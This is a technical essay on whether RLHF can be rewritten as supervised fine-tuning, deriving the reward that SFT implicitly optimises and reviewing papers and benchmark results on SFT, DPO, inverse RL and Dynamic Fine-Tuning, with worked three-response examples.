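# Can RLHF be reduced to supervised fine-tuning, and what is lost when the reward is restricted?

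## Training on examples and training on a reward

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) both adjust a language model after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. SFT continues the same kind of training on a much smaller set of example responses, which people often write for this purpose. RLHF trains the model to produce responses that score well on a reward, a number that a second model assigns after learning from human judgments about which of two responses is better. Developers usually run SFT before RLHF.

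SFT is far easier to run than RLHF, so practitioners keep asking whether they need a reward or any reinforcement learning if they do SFT well enough. One can algebraically rewrite the standard form of RLHF as SFT as long as the reward has one particular form, which the example data determine. It is harder to say how much is lost by restricting the reward in this way, because that depends on exactly what the two methods optimise.

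### Policies and the SFT loss

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying those probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write this as

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

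where x is the prompt and y a response of T tokens. In reinforcement learning, a rule that gives probabilities to actions is a policy, so π is a policy. One can treat each token as an action, or the whole response as a single action. In the standard RLHF set-up, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reward arrives once for the complete response, and the response has no influence on which prompt comes next. The algebra is shorter for whole responses, and π(y|x) below always means the probability of a complete response.

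Example responses come from somewhere: a team of labellers, a stronger model, a filtered archive. Call the distribution that they come from the demonstration distribution, p_demo(y|x). If ten labellers would answer the same prompt in ten ways, p_demo spreads over all ten answers, even though the dataset may hold only one of them. SFT lowers the loss

L_SFT(π) = − Σ_y p_demo(y|x) log π(y|x)

and in practice a trainer replaces the sum with an average over the dataset. The loss falls when the model gives more probability to the responses that the demonstrators give.

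This is the same thing as bringing the model closer to p_demo, in a precise sense. The KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) from one distribution to another is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes its value. With the target in first place it is the forward KL, an average over the target's samples. Splitting the logarithm gives

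KL(p_demo ‖ π) = L_SFT(π) − H(p_demo)

where H(p_demo) = − Σ_y p_demo log p_demo is the entropy of the demonstrations, a measure of how much they vary. The entropy does not depend on the model. Lowering the SFT loss therefore lowers the forward KL by the same amount, and a model flexible enough to represent p_demo reaches the minimum of both by matching it exactly. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, derive the identity for pretraining, where the text corpus takes the place of the demonstrations. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, give it for fine-tuning, with one assumption worth noticing: they take the examples to be samples from the optimal policy. The identity holds without that assumption. Labellers' answers need not be optimal for anything, and SFT will still steer the model towards them.

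The reverse KL, KL(π ‖ p_demo), puts the model first and is an average over the model's own samples. A small example with one prompt and only three possible responses, A, B and C, shows how the two directions differ. The middle column gives each response's probability under the reference model, π_ref, which is the model before fine-tuning.

| Response | Reference model π_ref | Demonstrations p_demo |
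|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 |

With natural logarithms, the SFT loss of the reference model is 1.216. The entropy of the demonstrations is 1.030, and the difference, 0.186, is the forward KL. Training can remove at most that 0.186, because the variation among the demonstrators would remain even if the model copied them perfectly. The reverse KL between the same two distributions is nearly the same, at 0.193. The two measures differ much more for a model that never writes C and divides the rest in the demonstrators' proportions, 0.375 for A and 0.625 for B. Its forward KL is infinite because the demonstrators sometimes write C, but its reverse KL is only 0.223. Forward KL penalizes a model for leaving out something the target contains, while reverse KL penalizes it for producing what the target rarely or never contains.

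### The RLHF pipeline and its objective

The recipe that later systems built on comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI made out of its model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The SFT dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
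2. For 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine responses from the models. The team fitted a reward model r(x, y) to the rankings. For a pair in which the labeller preferred y_w to y_l, the loss is −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference.
3. On 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels, the model wrote its own responses and the reward model scored them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far any single update can move the policy, then made high-scoring responses more likely.

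Labellers preferred the SFT model to GPT-3, and the PPO models to the SFT model. The reward model also influenced the SFT step. Ouyang and colleagues found that the SFT loss on held-out demonstrations stopped improving after one pass through the data, but further passes raised both the reward-model score and human ratings. They trained for 16 passes and chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score rather than by how well it fit the demonstrations.

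Leaving out an optional term that mixes in pretraining text, the last step maximises, averaged over prompts,

J(π) = E_{y∼π}[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is KL-regularised RLHF. The first term is the expected reward of the model's own responses. The second penalises the model for moving away from the reference model, and it is a reverse KL because the average is taken over the model's own responses. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to mitigate over-optimisation, in which the model finds responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. The number β sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reward, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model.

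In the three-response example, suppose that β = 1 and that the reward is 1 for B and 0 for A and C. The reference model has an expected reward of 0.3 and no penalty, so J = 0.3. A model that matches p_demo has an expected reward of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.186, so J = 0.314. A model that always answers B has a reward of 1 but a penalty of 1.204, so J = −0.204. Always answering B becomes better than matching p_demo when β is 0.1, with J = 0.880 against 0.481. This reward does not specifically favor matching the demonstrations, and even at β = 1, some other policies score higher than p_demo.

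In the InstructGPT pipeline, π_ref is the model that has already gone through SFT. This is a sensible engineering choice, but it makes the two methods harder to compare because the RLHF model has been trained with both. To determine whether one can replace the other, both must start from the same π_ref, as they do in the example.

The penalty is also less widely used than it was. In the lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert reports that the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 have no KL penalty to a reference model, and that reasoning models had often dropped it earlier. Many of those recipes take their reward from a program that checks the answer, which is harder to fool than a model of human preferences. The exact link between reinforcement learning and KL divergence to a fixed target requires the penalty, so an algebraic reduction of RLHF to SFT covers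 the classical objective with β above zero but does not automatically extend to training runs that set β to zero.

### The practical case for a single loss

SFT needs a dataset, one model and one loss. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) lists four networks that a standard PPO run keeps in memory: the policy being trained, a frozen copy of the reference model, the reward model, and a critic that estimates how much reward a response will earn. The paper reports that PPO uses more than three times as much memory as SFT, and estimates that full PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model needs about 220 gigabytes when processing one example at a time.

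Generation takes time as well. Santacroce and colleagues ran a lower-memory version of PPO using LoRA, a technique that freezes the main weights and trains small add-on matrices. Each sample took 18.8 seconds, including 17.2 for inference (running the models) and 1.5 for updating weights. SFT avoids nearly all of this time because its responses already exist. The memory argument is weaker than the threefold figure suggests, because PPO with LoRA needed less memory than ordinary SFT, although a team can use LoRA for SFT too.

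In experiments by Santacroce and colleagues, the benefit of the RL stage depended heavily on how they implemented it. They used GPT-4 as a judge to measure how often each method's responses would beat those of the others on four datasets. For the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT averaged 48.6% and PPO with LoRA averaged 50.7%, a small gain for the added complexity. Their own variant of PPO, which shares one base network among all four roles, reached 55.5%. On questions from the website StackExchange, plain LoRA-PPO did slightly worse than SFT, and its models tended to learn to repeat their answers.

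*Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes the same burden in training runs on models of 7 and 29 billion parameters. It also reports a problem with normalising the reward scores by a moving average, a known remedy for unstable PPO. Normalising keeps the updates roughly the same size throughout training, which gradually makes the model worse late in the run.

Some of this has eased since. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift to methods without a critic, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each response with others sampled for the same prompt. GRPO still has to sample responses and score them. Lambert accepts that reinforcement learning (RL) takes far more infrastructure than SFT, but notes that RL methods keep performing better, for reasons that are hard to quantify. Anyone who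 proposes to do without RL has to explain those results.

Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) give the standard explanation for using a reward in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*: people recognise a good response more easily than they write one, so a model of their judgments can set a higher standard than their demonstrations do. They add that SFT can also teach a model to be truthful or safe, but it does not train for those qualities directly and depends on the data containing enough of them. Chaudhari and colleagues similarly distinguish SFT, which imitates behaviour that people find desirable, from RLHF, which tries to infer the objective behind that behaviour and then optimises it.

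The answer to the practitioners' question therefore depends on what "well enough" means. If p_demo is already the distribution of responses that everyone wants, it minimizes the SFT loss, and no reward can define a better target. But a model that fits the demonstrations perfectly also reproduces their flaws if the demonstrators fall short of what they themselves would prefer.

### What it would mean to reduce RLHF to SFT

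"RLHF reduces to SFT" can mean several things, and an argument for one of them does not settle the rest.

- Same optimum: the policy that maximises the RLHF objective is also the policy that minimises the SFT loss. This compares end points only. It says nothing about how training gets there, or whether it does.
- Same gradient: at given weights, an SFT update moves the model in the same direction as an RL update under some reward. This concerns each step of training.
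- Same trained model: with a finite dataset, an imperfect network and a limited budget, the two procedures produce models that behave alike. Only experiments can establish this.

Jiang and colleagues present SFT as a special case of reinforcement learning by rewriting its gradient as an RL gradient with a proxy reward that depends on the model's current probabilities. Replacing RL with SFT requires the opposite, a way to get the effect of a chosen reward from supervised updates. Methods such as SuperHF and reward-weighted SFT attempt this by filtering or weighting the examples.

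There is evidence of a gap between SFT and RL in trained models. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. One version of SFT trained only on the starting model's correct responses, while the RL runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. Where the two reached similar accuracy on the training task, the SFT models had lost considerably more performance on other tasks. The reward came from automatic checking rather than human preference, so the result bears on RLHF only by analogy. It does show that SFT and RL can produce different models even when they share a criterion for a good response. Exposure bias, the mismatch between training on given text and generating from the model's own text, is another suspected source of such differences.

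The three-response example shows how two objectives can share an optimum and still differ away from it. Forward and reverse KL to the demonstrations both reach zero only at (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), but for the model that never writes C, forward KL is infinite and reverse KL is 0.223. Algebra can completely settle only the claim about optima. Given π_ref, p_demo and β = 1, this requires finding the rewards for A, B and C under which KL-regularised RLHF would also end at (0.3, 0.5, 0.2).

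## The reward function that SFT implies

To find the rewards that lead to a given policy, it helps to first find the best policy for a given reward. A short formula gives this policy for any bounded reward and any β above zero, and one can then solve the formula for the reward.

### The best policy for a given reward

The response to one prompt does not affect the score on another, so it is enough to consider a single prompt x. Writing both parts of the RLHF objective as one sum over responses gives

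J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = − β Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ] )

This is nearly a reverse KL. The obstacle is that the terms in square brackets do not sum to 1, so they are not a probability distribution. Call their sum Z(x) and divide by it:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

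π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Replacing the square brackets by Z(x) π*(y|x) leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy appears only in the second term, which is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise. So π* is the only optimum, and the maximum score is β log Z(x).

In the three-response example with β = 1, a reward of 1 for B and 0 for A and C multiplies B's reference probability by e and leaves the other two unchanged. The products are 0.6, 0.815 and 0.1, which sum to Z = 1.515. Dividing by Z gives the optimum π* = (0.396, 0.538, 0.066), which scores 0.416. Matching the demonstrations scored 0.314 under this reward, and the shortfall of 0.102 equals the KL divergence from p_demo to π*.

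The formula rescales the probabilities that the reference model assigns to responses. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, derive from this that a rare response overtakes a common one only if its advantage in reward, divided by β, exceeds the logarithm of the ratio of the common response's reference probability to its own. B starts at half the probability of A, so it needs an advantage of more than 0.69β. An advantage of 1 is enough when β = 1 but not when β = 2.

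### A Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior. For β = 1, their appendix shows that the formula is an actual case of Bayes' rule by defining an event whose probability, given a response, is exp(r). For example, if r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the optimal policy is the reference model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of the same equivalence for general β.

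The literal reading needs rewards that are never positive, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The reward of 1 for B breaks that rule, but subtracting 1 from all three rewards fixes this. The rewards become (−1, 0, −1), the probabilities of the event become 0.37, 1 and 0.37, and Bayes' rule gives (0.396, 0.538, 0.066) as before. The result is unchanged because the subtraction multiplies every term and their sum Z by the same factor. In general, a reward shift, which adds to the reward any term c(x) that depends only on the prompt, changes every policy's score by the same amount and does not change the optimum.

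On this reading, β controls how strongly the evidence counts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that the model treats the observation as absolute truth when the penalty is weak and updates only modestly when it is strong. It also cautions that, in practice, an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance from the reference model.

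Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to argue that reward maximisation is incidental to RLHF. Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, which they call distribution collapse. Methods that minimise a forward KL to the same posterior, with no equivalent RL objective, get results comparable to KL-regularised RL. They conclude that RLHF works because it moves the policy towards a target distribution. They also separate the choice of target from the choice of how to approximate it, which is useful for comparing RLHF with SFT. They class SFT as a forward-KL fit to the training data.

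Their argument about collapse applies only at the optimum, though, and training may stop well short of it. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several works from 2025 that report better performance with β = 0. Setting β to 0 removes the penalty, so any mixture of the top-scoring responses is optimal and the reward no longer determines a single policy.

### Solving for the reward

Now set the optimum equal to the demonstration distribution. Taking logarithms of p_demo = π_ref exp(r/β)/Z and rearranging gives

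r(x, y) = β log( p_demo(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is a reward shift, and Z can take any positive value. Adding an arbitrary c(x) to β times the log ratio gives Z = exp(c(x)/β), which satisfies the equation for every c(x). The demonstrations and the reference model therefore fix only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt.

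The simplest choice is c(x) = 0, which gives the SFT-implied reward:

r_SFT(x, y) = β log( p_demo(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Li and Liu state the same result with the sign reversed, as an energy, a term from physics, where systems favour low-energy states. They solve for the energy that makes the optimum equal to p_demo and get −β log(p_demo/p_0), where p_0 is their reference model. They set the additive constant to zero "as a convention", so that Z = 1. They add that a practitioner running SFT never constructs this energy. The trainer only lowers the SFT loss, and the energy describes the result.

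With β = 1, the implied rewards are log(0.3/0.6) = −0.69 for A, log(0.5/0.3) = 0.51 for B and log(0.2/0.1) = 0.69 for C. Their exponentials are 0.5, 1.67 and 2. Multiplying these by the π_ref probabilities gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, 0.3 × 1.67 = 0.5 and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. These products sum to 1 and need no normalization, so the optimum is (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), which is the demonstration distribution.

C has the highest reward although the demonstrators wrote B more than twice as often. The SFT-implied reward measures how much more often the demonstrators give a response than the reference model does, and this can differ a great deal from how good the response is. Keeping the same demonstrations and starting from a reference model that gives each response a probability of one third reverses the position of C:

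| Response | p_demo | Implied reward, π_ref = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Implied reward, uniform π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.69 | −0.51 |

Both columns lead to the same final policy, but if we read the implied rewards as the demonstrators' values, we would conclude from one column that they like C best and from the other that they like it least. The scale of the rewards is equally arbitrary. Halving β halves every implied reward without changing the optimal policy, so β doesn't affect where SFT ends up. In RLHF with a reward that someone has chosen, β determines how far the policy moves.

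With the implied reward in place, log Z is zero and the objective from the first derivation becomes

J(π) = − β KL(π ‖ p_demo)

So KL-regularised RLHF under this reward minimises the reverse KL to the demonstrations, while SFT minimises the forward KL to the same distribution. Both objectives have the same optimal policy, but they can rate any other policy differently, as they do the model that never writes C. Maximising the implied reward without the KL penalty would produce a model that always answers C.

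The formula also requires the reference model to give some probability to every response the demonstrators write. If π_ref(y|x) is zero for a demonstrated response, the ratio is infinite, and no reward can produce that response because the optimal policy's probability is a multiple of π_ref(y|x). A language model's output layer gives every token some probability, so exact zeros are rare, but the implied reward can still become very large. A response that the reference model sometimes gives and the demonstrators never give has an implied reward of minus infinity.

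### The normalisation costs nothing

Any reward with a finite Z can be made to meet the requirement that exp(r/β) average to 1 under the reference model by subtracting β log Z(x) from it. This shift does not change the optimum, so the requirement does not make SFT less general than RLHF.

If the rewards are 0 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C, again with β = 1, the average of exp(r) is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 × 7.39 = 1.64, and its logarithm is 0.49. Subtracting 0.49 from each reward gives (−0.49, −0.49, 1.51), which satisfies the requirement. The optimal policy is (0.37, 0.18, 0.45) both before and after the shift. SFT would also produce this policy if the demonstrations came from that distribution.

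Developers also cannot detect the shift from the data they use to train reward models. The loss on a pair of responses depends only on the difference between their rewards, so any term that depends only on the prompt cancels. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) makes this point for models that generate images, where a policy determines its implicit reward up to a constant, β log Z, that cancels in every pairwise comparison. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, relies on this cancellation.

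The real restriction is the ratio p_demo/π_ref. The demonstrations and the reference model fix the differences in reward, so once both are chosen, there is no other way to express a preference.

### A derivation through total variation distance

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, reach a similar conclusion by a longer route. They want to show that SFT and DPO both search among pairs of a reward and its optimal policy, and that SFT is a special case of learning an implicit reward. They start from an objective with two parts:

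minimise D_f(π ‖ p_demo) + β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here D_f is an f-divergence, which has the form Σ p_demo f(π/p_demo) with f convex and f(1) = 0. Both directions of KL are f-divergences. Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, is also one, with f(u) = ½|u − 1|.

The derivation replaces the divergence by a maximisation over an auxiliary function, using the convex conjugate f*(t), the largest value of ut − f(u) over all u. The auxiliary function with its sign reversed plays the part of a reward. After exchanging the order of the two optimisations, the problem is to choose a reward that maximises

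− E_{y∼p_demo}[ f*(−r) ] − max_π { E_{y∼π}[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) }

The inner maximisation is the RLHF objective, and its maximum value is β log Z. For total variation, Wang and colleagues take f*(t) = t, which turns the expression into E_{y∼p_demo}[r] − β log Z. Writing r in terms of its optimal policy π cancels log Z and leaves β E_{y∼p_demo}[log π − log π_ref]. Since π_ref is fixed, maximising this over π is equivalent to SFT.

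The weak step in the derivation is f*(t) = t. Wang and colleagues take their conjugates from a table in *f-GAN* (2016), which gives this one only for t between −½ and ½. The identity fails outside that interval. The slope of f(u) = ½|u − 1| never exceeds ½, so for a larger t the quantity ut − f(u) grows without limit and the conjugate is infinite. The derivation therefore holds only for rewards that can be shifted to lie between −½ and ½, which means their range is at most 1.

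The implied rewards in the running example run from −0.69 to 0.69, a spread of 1.39, and no shift can fit them into the allowed range. Wang and colleagues work token by token, but A, B and C could each be a single token, so the example falls within their set-up. Solving their starting problem directly confirms the mismatch. With total variation and β = 1, matching the demonstrations gives an objective of 0.186, all of it from the KL penalty, while the policy (0.356, 0.483, 0.161) gives 0.177. SFT does not converge to the minimum, which is a compromise between the demonstrations and the reference model.

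A smaller β shrinks the implied rewards, and below about 0.72 they fit in the band, so p_demo solves the starting problem. But if the demonstrators never give some response that the reference model does give, that response has an implied reward of minus infinity at every β, so no β brings it into the band. Real demonstrations leave out a great many responses.

The second version of the paper, from July 2025, does not fix this. Its proof keeps the restriction on r for two lines and drops it in the next, and both of its tables of conjugates list the total-variation entry as t without restricting t to an interval. Wang and colleagues published the work at NeurIPS later that year, and the abstract still claims that SFT is a special case.

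The paper's main conclusion does not depend on the faulty step. Ordinary SFT is a forward-KL fit to the demonstrations, and its optimum, p_demo, is also the optimum of KL-regularised RLHF under r_SFT. That argument does not need total variation. However, the error removes the support for the suggestion that total variation explains why SFT takes the form it does.

Wang and colleagues also propose lowering the learning rate during SFT. In the final expression the reference model is a constant, so it contributes nothing to the gradient, and nothing in SFT keeps the policy near its starting point, however one derives SFT. The lower learning rate is meant to compensate. They tested this on two base models, fine-tuning each on UltraChat-200K and then applying DPO. They cut the SFT learning rate from the usual 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ for Llama-3-8B and to 1 × 10⁻⁶ for Mistral-7B. The table gives length-controlled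 win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the responses against those of a fixed competitor.

| Model | Stage | Usual learning rate | Lower learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | SFT only | 5.8% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | SFT, then DPO | 17.3% | 19.4% |
| Mistral-7B | SFT only | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| Mistral-7B | SFT, then DPO | 15.6% | 21.5% |

The paper gives the largest relative gain as 25%, but a rise from 15.6 to 21.5 is 38%. The models with the usual rate were public checkpoints from another team, while Wang and colleagues trained the others themselves, so more than the learning rate may have changed. With SimPO, a relative of DPO, as the second stage for Mistral, the score on a different benchmark, Arena-Hard, instead fell from 22.6% to 14.9%.

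They also tried two other f-divergences, Pearson χ² and squared Hellinger, which give losses in which the reference model affects the gradient. On AlpacaEval 2, both made the SFT models slightly worse and the models after DPO slightly better. With Pearson χ², Mistral's score after DPO rose from 21.5% to 23.1%. A lower learning rate and a loss that keeps π_ref both limit how far SFT moves the model, so the results are consistent with the idea that limiting this movement helps DPO, but the experiments do not test whether SFT learns a reward.

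### Fitting a reward to demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, on the assumption that the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. For language models, this offers a two-step alternative to SFT: find the reward that best explains the demonstrations, then train a policy on that reward. One might hope that this produces a better policy than copying the demonstrations would.

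If the reward can be any function, fitting a reward to the demonstrations and then optimising a policy against it gives the same result as SFT. The first step chooses r so that its optimal policy π* gives the demonstrations high probability, which means minimising −E_{y∼p_demo}[log π*(y|x)]. This is the SFT loss with π* in place of π. Since every policy that stays within the support of π_ref is optimal for some reward, the best r has p_demo as its optimal policy, and the second step returns the SFT solution.

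*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) contains a version of this result in terms of gradients. Its method learns a reward from demonstrations, and the update simplifies to two terms. The first raises the log-probability of a demonstration, and the second lowers the log-probability of a response sampled from the current model. The second term averages to zero, leaving only the SFT gradient on average, because the probabilities of all responses must sum to 1 and so cannot all rise together.

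A restricted reward changes the outcome because the policy can then follow the demonstrations only in the respects that the reward can express, and follows the reference model in all others. Suppose the reward can score A differently but must score B and C equally. Whatever scores it assigns, the optimal policy keeps B three times as likely as C, as in the reference model. The best fit to the demonstrations is then (0.3, 0.525, 0.175) rather than (0.3, 0.5, 0.2).

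The result also relies on nothing random happening between the model's choices. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) describes text generation as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token appended. A policy can therefore produce any distribution over complete responses, including the demonstrators'. In a conversation with a user or a task with unpredictable tool outputs, the model controls only part of the exchange, so algebra that treats all of it as the model's choice no longer applies directly.

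Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove the equivalence token by token. They use an existing method of inverse reinforcement learning called IQ-Learn, which learns a function Q(s, a), the long-run value of adding token a to text s. From Q one can compute the value of the text itself, V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a), and a policy with log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). With no discounting of later tokens and no extra penalty on the reward, IQ-Learn maximises

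E_{p_demo}[ Σ_t ( Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_{t+1}) ) − V(s_0) ]

where s_0 is the prompt. The value of each intermediate text appears exactly once with a minus sign, and one can pair it with the Q of the token that follows. V(s_0) goes with the first token, V(s_1) with the second, and so on, while the value of a finished response is zero. Each pair is the log-probability of one token, so the sum is the log-probability of the whole demonstration, and maximising it is SFT.

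The reward is less determined for individual tokens than for whole responses. For any function Φ of the text so far, adding Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) to each token's reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This is called potential-based shaping. Over a complete response, these additions cancel except at the two ends. If Φ is zero for finished responses, only −Φ(s_0) remains, so shaping redistributes reward among the tokens and shifts the total by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

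Li and colleagues then used a recovered reward to train SFT models further. They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 demonstrations and saved a copy of each halfway through. The reward for a token was its log-probability under the finished SFT model minus its log-probability under the halfway copy. After reinforcement learning on this reward, GPT-4o rated the new models' responses above those of the SFT models in 57.3% to 66.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. When they used the SFT model's log-probability alone as the reward, which favours short responses because log-probabilities are never positive, the figure fell to between 44.5% and 50.6%.

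The closed form suggests that these gains do not contradict the claim that optimising the recovered reward only returns the SFT solution, because that claim requires the same reference model in the reward and in the penalty. Li and colleagues began reinforcement learning from the finished SFT model but measured reward against the halfway copy. Suppose SFT has reached (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), the halfway copy was at (0.45, 0.4, 0.15), and a KL penalty with β = 1 now keeps the policy close to the finished model. The optimum is (0.18, 0.57, 0.24), which lies beyond the demonstrations in the direction that SFT was already moving. On this account, the second stage extrapolates from the demonstrations, and whether that helps depends on whether the demonstrators would have wanted more of the same change.

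## The reward inside the SFT gradient

The SFT-implied reward comes from comparing optimal policies. Comparing single training updates instead gives a second argument for calling SFT a case of reinforcement learning, but with a different reward. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) derive this reward in *On the Generalization of SFT*, conclude that it is badly designed, and propose a correction.

### From the SFT gradient to a policy gradient

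Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty maximises the expected reward of the model's own responses. The gradient of that expected reward, known as the policy gradient, is

∇ E_{y∼π}[ r(x, y) ] = E_{y∼π}[ r(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x) ]

Moving the model's weights in the direction of the vector ∇ log π(y|x) makes the response y more likely. The model samples a response y, and training moves the weights in that direction in proportion to the reward.

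SFT on a single demonstration y* moves the weights along ∇ log π(y*|x) and samples nothing. To compare the two, Wu and colleagues use importance sampling, which computes an average over one distribution from samples of another by weighting each sample with the ratio of its two probabilities. Let 1[y = y*] be 1 for the demonstrated response and 0 for every other. Then

∇ log π(y*|x) = Σ_y 1[y = y*] ∇ log π(y|x)

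= Σ_y π(y|x) × ( 1[y = y*] / π(y|x) ) × ∇ log π(y|x)

= E_{y∼π}[ ( 1[y = y*] / π(y|x) ) ∇ log π(y|x) ]

The second line only multiplies and divides by π(y|x). In the last line, the fraction takes the place of the reward in the policy gradient. The demonstrated response therefore gets a reward of 1/π(y*|x), and every other response gets 0. For example, the reward is 100 for a demonstrated response with a probability of 0.01 and 2 for one with a probability of 0.5.

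This reward is very limited because it is never negative and does not reflect quality. Two demonstrations with the same probability under the model earn the same reward, even if one is much better. A response outside the data earns 0 whether it is a good paraphrase of the demonstration or nonsense.

Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so the lack of negative rewards matters less than it seems. In the three-response example, suppose the demonstration is B, to which the reference model gives a probability of 0.3. Rewards of (0, 3.33, 0) and (−1, 2.33, −1) for A, B and C produce the same expected update. But A and C get the same reward whatever constant is subtracted, so SFT on a single demonstration cannot penalize one undemonstrated response more than another.

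### A reward that changes with the policy

With many demonstrators, the reward averaged over their responses is p_demo(y|x)/π(y|x). At the reference model, this is 0.5 for A, 1.67 for B and 2 for C, which are the exponentials of the log-ratio rewards at β = 1.

Those values hold only for the first update, because π is the model being trained. As the model gives C more probability, the reward for C falls. Once the model matches the demonstrators, all three responses have a reward of 1 and the expected gradient is zero. SFT reaches the demonstration distribution only because this "reward" keeps changing. If a trainer froze the rewards at 0.5, 1.67 and 2 and maximised the expected reward, the model would end up always answering C.

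The reward in the SFT gradient, p_demo(y|x)/π(y|x), depends on the policy being trained, whereas an ordinary reward function gives a response the same score whichever policy produced it. Its expected value is Σ_y π(y|x) × p_demo(y|x)/π(y|x), which equals 1 for any policy that gives every demonstrated response some probability, so maximising it cannot favour one such policy over another. The SFT update matches the policy-gradient formula only if one holds the ratio constant during each step.

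In KL-regularised RLHF with the log-ratio reward, the training signal also changes with the policy, because the KL penalty depends on the policy. The reward and penalty add up to β log(p_demo/π), the logarithm of the ratio in the SFT gradient. Both methods stop changing the policy once it matches p_demo, but they weight the corrections differently before then.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu and colleagues regard the factor 1/π as a flaw. It becomes very large when the model finds a demonstration unlikely, and they argue that this destabilises training and makes the model overfit rare examples. Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss on each token by the probability that the model currently gives that token:

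L_DFT = − Σ_t sg[ π(y_t|x, y_{<t}) ] log π(y_t|x, y_{<t})

Here y_{<t} is the demonstrated text before token t, and sg ("stop gradient") means the trainer holds the factor constant when computing the gradient. The change takes one line of code. The new factor cancels 1/π, so every demonstrated token gets a reward of 1.

They trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of math problems, and tested them on five benchmarks, including Math500 and the AIME 2024 competition. The table gives average accuracy in percent over 16 attempts per problem.

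| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

DFT also helped with code. On the HumanEval benchmark, SFT lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score from 62.2% to 54.9%, while DFT raised it to 67.7%. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, SFT improved accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT reduced it to 30.1%. Wu and colleagues explain that weighting by the model's confidence reinforces its existing predictions, which doesn't help it learn new facts.

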